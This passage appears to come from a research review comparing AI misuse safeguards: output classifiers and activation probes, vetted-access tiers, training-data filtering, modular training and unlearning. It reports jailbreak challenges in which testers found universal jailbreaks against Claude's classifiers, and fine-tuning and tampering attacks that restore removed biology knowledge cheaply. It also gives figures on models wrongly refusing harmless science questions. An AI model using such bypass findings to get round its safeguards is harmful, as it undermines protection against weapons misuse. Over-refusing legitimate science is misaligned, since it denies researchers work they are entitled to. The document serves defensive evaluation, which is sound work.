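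The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 synthetic attacks. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, but this increase was not statistically significant.

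These figures are strong evidence that a filter stops many attacks that refusal training misses. They are weaker evidence that it stops skilled people who can study and adapt to it, because the human testers faced the stricter prototype.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor that needs much less computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the reply alongside the request, which gives it context that neither text provides alone. This classifier more than halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but it required 50% more computing than the earlier filter.

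To reduce the computing needed, they put a smaller classifier in front of the stronger one. It checks everything and passes anything doubtful to the stronger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first classifier can be fairly crude as long as it misses very little. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

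The final version uses a probe, a check that reads the model's activations and needs even less compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The table compares the four systems. A serious flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing used by the filter, relative to the first system | Serious flaws per 1,000 attack attempts | Traffic refused |
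|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then stronger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the filter in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

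The savings are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious flaw in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. With only one flaw, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the first system's rate. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between some of the tests, and the filters did not all protect the same model.

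### Reading activations to control outputs

The probe multiplies the activations h by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The earlier two-number example shows how this works. With w = (0.6, −0.8) and b = 0, the virology activation (6, 2) gives 2, or a probability of 0.88. The activation for other biology, (3, 6), gives −3, or a probability of 0.05.

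The real probe uses activations from every layer, but it still adds very little computation because the model has already produced those activations. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations.

A single odd token could easily stop a harmless reply, so the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise, an exchange that starts harmlessly and turns hazardous later would train the probe to flag the harmless beginning.

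When the probe refers an exchange to the stronger classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination did better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

A probe that reads the model's activations blurs the line between output filtering and representation engineering. It relies on the same idea as a steering vector but doesn't change the activations, and the system still works by blocking text. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. A company that only buys access to someone else's model could not add such a probe, because it never sees the activations.

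### Rare hazards and frequent false alarms

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than hazardous ones, because hazardous requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are hazardous. A filter that detects 95% of the hazardous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would block 95 hazardous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

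| Type of request | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are hazardous. Even if the false-alarm rate were halved to 0.05%, the classifiers would still block about 5,000 harmless requests a day. The provider therefore can't treat one blocked request as a sign of bad intent. It learns more from repeated blocks, and Anthropic suggests investigating users who keep triggering the classifiers.

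The five missed requests are also more serious than they seem, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though, and the provider may notice the pattern and suspend the account.

Some users get more false alarms than others, so a low average can hide a high rate for scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Even after the improvement in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 still refused about 43% of SecureBio's harmless biology questions, many of which are deliberately close to hazardous subjects.

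*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 models. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 hazardous prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer for anyone. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of the hazardous prompts, 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest, 96.4%. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

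The trade-off is sometimes smaller. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusal rate on hazardous prompts from 45.5% to 73.5%, with little change in how many harmless ones it answered. Nearly all of its refusals in July came from a filter, whereas none had in May. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A provider's safeguards can improve or weaken within a few weeks, and users may not be told.

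### Matching answers to verified users

A classifier that only processes text may have trouble distinguishing a virologist who repeatedly triggers the filter from an attacker. Confirmation from an employer is harder to fake than a user's claims about themselves in a prompt, so Wybitul proposes combining the classifier with access controls based on verified identity.

The provider would define categories of output, such as advanced virology, and publish the credentials each one requires. When a classifier assigned an answer to a category, the system would check whether the user had those credentials. Ordinary questions would require no credentials. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests, whatever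 the user's credentials.

If the classifier was confident and the user had no credentials, the system would refuse and list the ones needed. In borderline cases it would answer but keep more detailed records for later review. Verified users would get answers without interruption, although the provider would still log them.

The provider could use existing filters to recognise the categories. Wybitul also suggests using gradient routing to train switchable modules, so that the provider could tell the subject is virology when the model activates its virology module. That part of the proposal is theoretical.

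The BioTIER prompts follow a similar division. Marshall and colleagues would restrict a very narrow set of topics for almost everyone, give verified researchers access to a middle group, and leave the rest of biology open to all. The middle group includes general methods of virus engineering, which many legitimate laboratories need.

Wybitul acknowledges that verifying users raises problems with privacy and unequal access, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Credentials also show who a person is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend to do. Someone with a real laboratory job could misuse an answer or lose control of their account.

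### What OpenAI offers vetted users

By 2026, OpenAI had put a version of this idea into practice with its Daybreak programme, which gives approved cybersecurity workers access to models that refuse fewer requests. Many defenders had complained of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. It recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. This tier provides general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with adjusted safeguards. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

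According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of defenders' requests, the Blue version with 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%.

According to Axios, the Blue version lacks the system-level cybersecurity guardrails. If so, removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, probably because the model's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train another model for these users. This weakens one attraction of output-level control, that a provider can give everyone the same model and change only the permissions.

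OpenAI controls access to both tiers with identity checks, monitoring and legal agreements. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that Daybreak users have also needed a physical security key since 1 September, which makes a stolen password less useful. OpenAI also considers what applicants intend to do and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users turn on the reduced refusals per request in the Codex app.

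Approved security companies can also build the models into products for their own clients, so they partly control who benefits. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and other support for people protecting essential services, who might otherwise miss out.

OpenAI offers a specialised biology model called GPT-Rosalind. In May, the company extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The model became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026), and in October OpenAI added sponsored access for eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Vetting supplements safeguards in the model and the system around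 it, all of which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers.

### Experts still find ways through

Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and its own tests support this. In February 2025, it invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by the first classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. None obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

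Later tests suggest that such attacks became harder to find. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against separate input and output classifiers, which took 27 hours each on average. They found one against the classifier that read requests and replies together, which took 100 hours. Participants in the reward programme found none against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did after substantial effort. Nobody found one against the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, although one person found a less general but still serious flaw after 30 hours.

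A successful attack may also produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on advanced science questions using two different attacks. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers find the gap between the two scores worrying because it suggests that somebody could develop an attack that damages the model's abilities less.

Reward programmes differ from real attacks in ways that can overstate or understate the risk. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, although in normal use it could have fixed flaws as they appeared. But it paid participants to report what they found, and a real attacker would have good reason to keep a working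 method secret.

Users can get some hazardous answers without any special skill. Marshall and colleagues found one hazardous topic, left unnamed for safety, on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. The four models that refused the largest number of hazardous prompts overall still answered up to 83% of those on this topic. Users can also choose a provider with weaker controls. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, although the test did not check whether its answers were correct.

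## What each method costs in useful ability and computing

How much useful ability legitimate users lose depends on the subject as well as the method, because some hazardous knowledge overlaps heavily with useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that when the overlap is large, it may be impossible for any method to separate the two cleanly.

### Whole fields and their neighbours

A developer might want to separate virology from everything else, or to separate the dangerous part of virology from the part that vaccine researchers need. Experiments have mostly tested the first kind of separation. Even GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on papers about operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, without separating attack from defence.

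It seems possible to separate a whole field with a moderate loss of ability elsewhere. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing only the biology articles reduced ability in the neighbouring sciences by the equivalent of 7% of training compute. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter would have reduced it more, since it would also have caught the biology inside other articles. Removing the neighbouring subjects as well raised that loss to 67% but barely reduced ability in biology any further, so widening a filter beyond the field seems to remove a lot of useful ability for little benefit.

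Hazardous text can also help a model with subjects that look unrelated. In Roland and colleagues' 400-million-parameter models, perfect filtering gave a compute ratio of 0.92 on general text, while a filter that missed half the hazardous papers gave 0.99. They think the missed papers probably taught the model things it could use on other subjects.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the published results and concluded that filtering creates durable limits when it covers an entire scientific or engineering domain. It does not seem to do so for niche scientific topics, or for simple tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests, though the evidence for these exceptions is uneven.

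### Halving the biology data in gpt-oss

The best-known negative result concerns gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material on the model's pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

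To see whether the cut had mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same cut. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide its knowledge. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general scores predicted, but it did not.

This is good evidence that halving the data is too mild, but weak evidence about filtering. A model trained on half the text about a subject should at worst do about as well on it as an unfiltered model halfway through training, which is a compute ratio of about 0.5. Removing biology from Wikipedia lowered the ratio to 0.05. The two OpenAI models also differ in ways other than their biology data, and any of those differences could have hidden an effect.

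Wallace and colleagues conclude only that filtering brought no easy gains. They add that an attacker may also see no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology text. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it. This is hard to check because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

### Narrow topics in a genome model

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied Evo 2, a model that predicts genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The researchers retrained the seven-billion-parameter version on some of these viruses and measured how well it predicted others it had not seen.

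A model trained without sequences from a single species needed less than an hour of retraining on one processor to predict that species as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. Excluding a whole genus, the next larger biological grouping, was much more effective. In one family of viruses, much longer retraining lowered the model's perplexity on the missing genus by only about 20%, and in another it had no significant effect. A narrow exclusion therefore gives little protection if close relatives of the excluded material are available.

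Even with the broad exclusion, the model's activations held enough information before retraining to predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as a comparable model trained without the exclusion. Both models predicted poorly, with correlations of around 0.16 between predicted and measured effects. The researchers say their results don't show a real-world threat, and that they aren't claiming filtering is completely ineffective.

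It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Related viruses share long stretches of genetic sequence, so one virus's sequence may provide more information about another virus than a paper about the first would.

### When bad data makes a model easier to control

Removing toxic text from training data can backfire. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They then steered the models' activations away from toxicity. The table shows some of the results, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100.

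| Training data | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic without steering, but easier to correct. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and raised perplexity by about 3%, compared with 32% for the clean model. Adding more than 10% toxic text made the steered models more toxic again.

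The researchers suggest that rare concepts overlap more with others, which makes them harder to steer cleanly. They measure the overlap of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose a model represents toxicity along (0.6, −0.8) and some harmless concept along (1, 0). The overlap is 0.6, so moving the activation one unit along the first direction moves it 0.6 units along the second. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the overlap for a rare kind of sequence fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

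Some overlap is unavoidable. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). This minimum is 0.43 for the tiny model, which has 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, but only about 0.016 for a million concepts in 4,000 dimensions. So in a large model, how training arranges the directions probably matters much more than the limited number of dimensions.

The result supports keeping some bad data when the aim is to shape a model's behaviour and the provider controls how it runs, since a model may need to know what an insult is to avoid one. It does not transfer easily to hazardous knowledge, because the more a model has learned about dangerous pathogens, the more it can help anyone who turns the steering off.

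Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of how systems fail. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive skill without harming defensive skill, and nobody seems to have tested this directly. Part of offensive skill probably comes from general programming ability, which few developers would give up. A developer may have to restrict cybersecurity as a whole or grant access based on who is asking.

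### How label quality changes the trade-off

When labels are accurate, filtering is the standard that other methods try to match, and GRAM and LoRA adapters come close. GRAM's results with half the labels removed suggest that missing labels change this ranking. Shilov and colleagues tested this in more detail with their English and Spanish stories, varying how much Spanish the classifier caught and how much English it flagged by mistake. Whenever the classifier missed any Spanish, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did, especially when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it. But SGTM also had a higher loss on English across most of the range, and this penalty was greatest when the classifier was accurate, which is when developers have the least need for SGTM.

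Researchers differ on how accurate filters must be for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models would need increasingly accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer spends enough compute on pretraining. Both could be true, because attackers choose the documents they plant for their effect, while the ordinary harmful documents that a filter misses may teach the model much less. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

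Filtering looks like the better choice for a developer who needs only one version of a model and has a classifier as good as the best published ones. Compartmentalisation becomes more attractive as labels get worse or the number of versions grows.

### Which methods have met in the same test

Roland and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing filtering, GRAM, LoRA adapters, separate fine-tuned copies and MaxEnt unlearning on the same data. All except filtering had the same training compute. Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with several kinds of gradient routing, but they included RMU only in the retraining test, so their results do not show how much RMU reduces useful ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering and circuit breaking together.

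The toxicity experiments also compare steering with prompting and with preference training based on an AI model's ratings of replies. For the model trained on clean data, medium steering and preference training raised the loss on ordinary text by almost the same amount, to 2.72 and 2.71. Steering lowered the toxicity score from 41.4 to 28.3, while preference training lowered it only to 38.9. A short instruction to answer respectfully lowered it to 32.1 and barely changed the loss. On a second set of test prompts, the instruction had almost no effect, but steering still worked well.

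Nobody appears to have put a compartmentalised model and an output filter through the same test. Even then, the results would be hard to compare, because researchers measure the effect of compartmentalisation in training compute and the effect of filtering in refused requests. If loss falls as the 0.1 power of compute, as in the earlier illustration, losing 5% of the compute raises loss by about half a percent. That makes the model very slightly worse for every user, whereas a filter that wrongly blocks a request denies one user the whole answer. Biologists are more likely than most users to have requests wrongly blocked.

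A fair test would give both systems the same harmless and hazardous virology questions and count the useful answers from each. Until someone runs it, any claim that one approach keeps more useful ability than the other rests on different kinds of evidence for each.

### Paying for several versions of a model

With n hazardous domains, each either on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible capability profiles. If one full training run costs C, the three main ways of providing them cost roughly

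- filtering for each profile: k × C, where k is the number of profiles offered, up to 2ⁿ
- one modular run: C / (1 − p), where p is the loss on general text as a share of training compute
- one filtered run with adapters: C × (1 + n × a), where a is the cost of one adapter as a share of the main run

SGTM's penalty on general knowledge puts *p* at about 5%, though GRAM's may well be smaller. We can estimate *a* from the 800-million-parameter experiment. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, and for most domains the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general text, making about 80 million tokens, or 0.5% of the 16 billion in the main run.

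| Hazardous domains | Possible profiles | Filtering for every profile | One modular run | One filtered run with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 runs | 1.05 runs | 1.01 runs |
| 4 | 16 | 16 runs | 1.05 runs | 1.02 runs |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 runs | 1.05 runs | 1.05 runs |

The huge saving in computing is relative to repeated training, which a developer would probably avoid anyway. Modules save little or nothing compared with adapters, and the differences between the last two columns are too small to trust. Adapters would also need more computing if each domain had much more text. Roland and colleagues report a fivefold saving for five of the sixteen possible profiles, and their adapters achieved it too.

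The choice between modules and adapters therefore depends mainly on how well they work. Modules did better when combined and when labels were missing, but adapters leave pretraining unchanged. Their trade-offs also differ. When Roland and colleagues gave more of the adapter budget to general text, the compute ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on general stories, fell from 1.06 to 0.90 on the topics that approved users were meant to keep, and stayed about the same on the removed topics. With GRAM, a developer can instead give approved users more ability by accepting less complete removal for everyone else.

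Both methods also save memory. Five separate models with 800 million weights each have 4 billion in total, while one GRAM model with four modules has about 1 billion. Each active module adds about 6% to the weights in use, and with all of them off, the model is roughly its ordinary size. Separate fine-tuned copies need no more training compute than adapters in this comparison, but the provider must store and serve every copy, even those that few people use.

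### A one-off cost or a permanent one

Limiting a model during training uses computing once, while an output filter uses it every time the model runs. Which method uses less in total depends on how much people use the model.

Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes about 2. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and Q the number of tokens the model processes in use. If the training method costs a fraction p of the training compute and the filter adds a fraction f to the running compute, the two cost the same when

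p × 6ND = f × 2NQ

and therefore

Q = 3 × (p / f) × D

Anthropic's first published classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, and its January 2026 system adds roughly 1%. The next table compares these figures with SGTM's 5% penalty and with O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive data filter, which used 0.83% of training compute. The token counts assume a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, as Beam was.

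| Training method | Break-even with a filter adding 23.7% | Break-even with a filter adding 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, 0.83% | 2.5 trillion tokens | 59 trillion tokens |
| SGTM, 5% | 15 trillion tokens | 357 trillion tokens |

For a provider processing a trillion tokens a day, the computing saved by using SGTM instead of the older classifiers would offset the computing SGTM requires in about two weeks. Against the newer classifiers, this would take almost a year. Data filtering would reach that point within about two months in either case. Output filters now need less computing, which has weakened the economic argument for compartmentalisation much more than the argument for data filtering.

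The break-even point changes if vetted users need their own version. Training a second model from scratch takes a whole extra run, so p is 100%. Against a filter that adds 1%, the break-even point is then 300 times the training data, or about 7,140 trillion tokens, which would take almost 20 years to reach at a trillion tokens a day. Teaching the missing subject to a model trained on filtered data, for instance with an adapter, avoids most of that extra computing.

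These figures are rough, partly because Shilov and colleagues measured the 5% penalty on a model with only 254 million weights. The calculation also assumes that one method replaces the other. A provider that filters its training data for virology would probably still run an output filter for other dangers, so it would save little or nothing on running costs. A developer releasing open weights can't rely on an output filter, since anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

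### The four approaches side by side

Correcting a mistake can take more computing than the method itself. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may learn only after a long training run that data curation has failed, and may then have to start again. Output filters are much easier to correct, as the one-week change to Claude Opus 5.5 showed. The table therefore includes what it takes to change the rule later. The figures come from models of very different sizes, so they should not be read as a ranking.

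| Approach | Useful ability lost | Training cost | Running cost | Cost of changing the rule later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Under 2 points on MMLU in the 6.9-billion-parameter models; more in neighbouring subjects | Under 1% extra for one profile; up to a full run for each further profile | None | A new run to remove another subject; further training to restore one |
| Data compartmentalisation | Equivalent to about 1% to 6% of training compute on general text in most tests | About one run for all profiles | None with modules off; about 6% more weights in use for each active module | Almost none for a subject with its own module; probably a new run for any other |
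| Representation engineering | 1 or 2 points on MMLU with RMU, but large losses in virology and computer security; strong steering can damage all text | A short extra training run, or almost none for steering | None for changed weights; very little for steering | Another short training run, or a new steering vector |
| Output-level methods | 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused by Anthropic's January 2026 filter; about 43% of harmless biology questions refused by Claude Opus 5.5 in a deliberately difficult test | Small compared with pretraining | About 1% to 24% for filters; none for refusal training | New rules and a retrained classifier, or more refusal training |

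## Whether the limits hold against retraining, supplied information and reasoning

The drawbacks in the last table are justified only if the limits last. A restricted capability can return if someone retrains the model on the subject, if a prompt or search result supplies the missing information, or if the model infers that information from the knowledge it still has.

### Measuring a limit by what it costs to undo

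Fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining, so any model that can learn from text can learn a hazardous subject. Anyone with the weights, enough text on the subject and enough computing power can undo any limit. Casper and colleagues therefore think developers can only hope to make harmful retraining difficult enough.

One way to measure this is to compare the attacker's cost with the cost of teaching the subject from scratch:

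durability = cost of restoring the capability / cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it

A result near 0 means the knowledge was still in the weights, and a result near 1 means the attacker had to teach the model the subject from scratch. In the Wikipedia experiment, if the strictly filtered model is treated as never having learned biology, Selective Gradient Masking scores 1 and the unlearning method RMU scores 0.14. A defence can score above 1 if it makes the subject harder to learn. For example, Glarou and Jaggi's extra training steps made their largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone did.

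A perfect filter scores 1 by definition, but it may still stop no one, because teaching a model the subject from scratch may be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 305 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing for one such run at about $50. The original pretraining took five days on 128 processors, roughly 1,500 times as much computing. The retraining did not bring the filtered models level with the unfiltered one, although Rosati and colleagues later did so on their own test questions with far fewer updates.

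That estimate leaves out the effort of finding good text and the skill needed to use it, which probably matter more than the computing. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining the text is a serious obstacle. The skill needed is probably falling. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering experiments and can already program, describes getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026).

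### Unlearning against eleven attacks

Unlearning methods have a poor record on durability. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one released by another team, for 65 in all. They tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge with eleven attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

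To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated a score that rewards forgetting and penalises damage to everything else:

score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

W and W′ are the model's results on the WMDP biology questions before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the result from guessing. U and U′ are its general ability before and after, measured as a weighted average of three tests in which conversation quality counts for half. Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, lowered the biology result from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01. Its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, the best of the eight.

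The table shows how well four of the methods held up. The last column gives the conversation score out of 10.

| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

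Fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps defeated every method that left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, mostly resisted them, but its model could barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues consider TAR's resistance unremarkable because its score was only 0.09.

The prompt attacks recovered much less than the tampering attacks, which supports the view that unlearning may be good enough for a hosted model. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, it recovered at least as much as an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers building the defences. A provider could therefore prepare for jailbreaks nobody has found yet by fine-tuning a copy of its own model and treating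 the result as a cautious estimate of what a clever user might extract.

These results come from one fairly small model tested on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers applied every defence after pretraining. Casper and colleagues suggest that such defences might last longer if developers ran them for much longer or built them into pretraining, but they also think there may be a basic limit to how deeply later training can remove knowledge. Data filtering, Selective Gradient Masking and Roland and colleagues' removable modules, which all act during pretraining, have so far resisted retraining much better than the unlearning methods tested alongside them.

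### What it cost to restore filtered protein models

The October 2026 study of protein language models shows that this advantage may be small in absolute terms. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights.

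The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared unfiltered data with up to four filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of entries), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

Before retraining, the filters worked well. Models trained with the broadest filter predicted viral proteins worse than unfiltered models did, and the gap was wider in larger models. The filter hardly changed predictions of other proteins. In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

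The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing this took for the broadest filter, measured on viruses of unclassified families and viruses that infect bacteria. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The study gives the dollar figure for the largest model, and the other dollar figures apply the same rate.

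| Weights | Computing to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in pretraining. The recovery does not seem superficial. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored 3-billion-weight model predicted the effects of viral mutations almost exactly as well as an unfiltered model given the same training.

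These filters score about 1 on the durability measure because the models had never seen the removed proteins. But in this field, undoing a filter with that score costs less than $80 in computing. A lack of data or skill might hold back someone retraining a language model, but it is less of an obstacle here because most of the sequences are public.

More hopefully, the cost of restoring a model rose with its size. Larger models learned more from each step, but filtering had also weakened them more, so they needed more data to recover, both in total and as a share of their pretraining data. Rathi and Radford found no such increase in the share for text models. Between the two largest protein models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If that continued, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost about $16,000 to $26,000, which might deter an individual but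 not a well-funded group. This is a guess based on two sizes of a different kind of model, and the researchers trained each model only once.

They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling the data could work because the models needed sequences from a virus family to predict that family well, and gained little from sequences from other families.

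### A test that would settle the retraining question

Retraining studies are hard to compare because they use different measures of effort (tokens, steps or dollars) and ability (loss or exam scores). *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests for tampered models. It checks that the tampering has not ruined the model's general ability, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. Its main measure of harm scores how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. A filtered model might score high on this measure by confidently making things up, so the test is better suited to evaluating refusal training than filtering.

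A better test of filtering would give several outside teams a fixed budget and a filtered model as large as those now on the market, but not the removed text. At each level of spending, the teams would report how well the model performed realistic tasks on a harmless stand-in for the hazardous subject. They would repeat the test with an unfiltered model whose only safeguard was training to refuse. The difference in what they spent to reach the same performance would show what filtering adds, including the cost of finding the text.

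Developers rarely publish tests, even simpler ones. Casper and colleagues could find a pre-release retraining test for only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### When the model can look things up

Pasting a paper into a prompt takes far less effort than retraining a model. When the prompt included the abstract of a hazardous paper, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the paper nearly as well as the unfiltered one. If a model can search the web, the user may not even need to find the paper.

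In 2026, there was a public disagreement about whether filtering training data is worth doing. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. He accepted that filtering's main advantage is that nobody can jailbreak or steal knowledge a model does not have. But he reported that removing only information directly about these weapons had fairly small effects, and that removing more had mixed results. Going further would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

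Wei also expected the problem to get worse as models did more of their own research with tools and relied less on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering the material that tools retrieve, but did not find this gave enough assurance. Wei preferred the company's output classifiers, which it can update when new attacks appear. He did not rule out filtering for other subjects, particularly those with little beneficial use.

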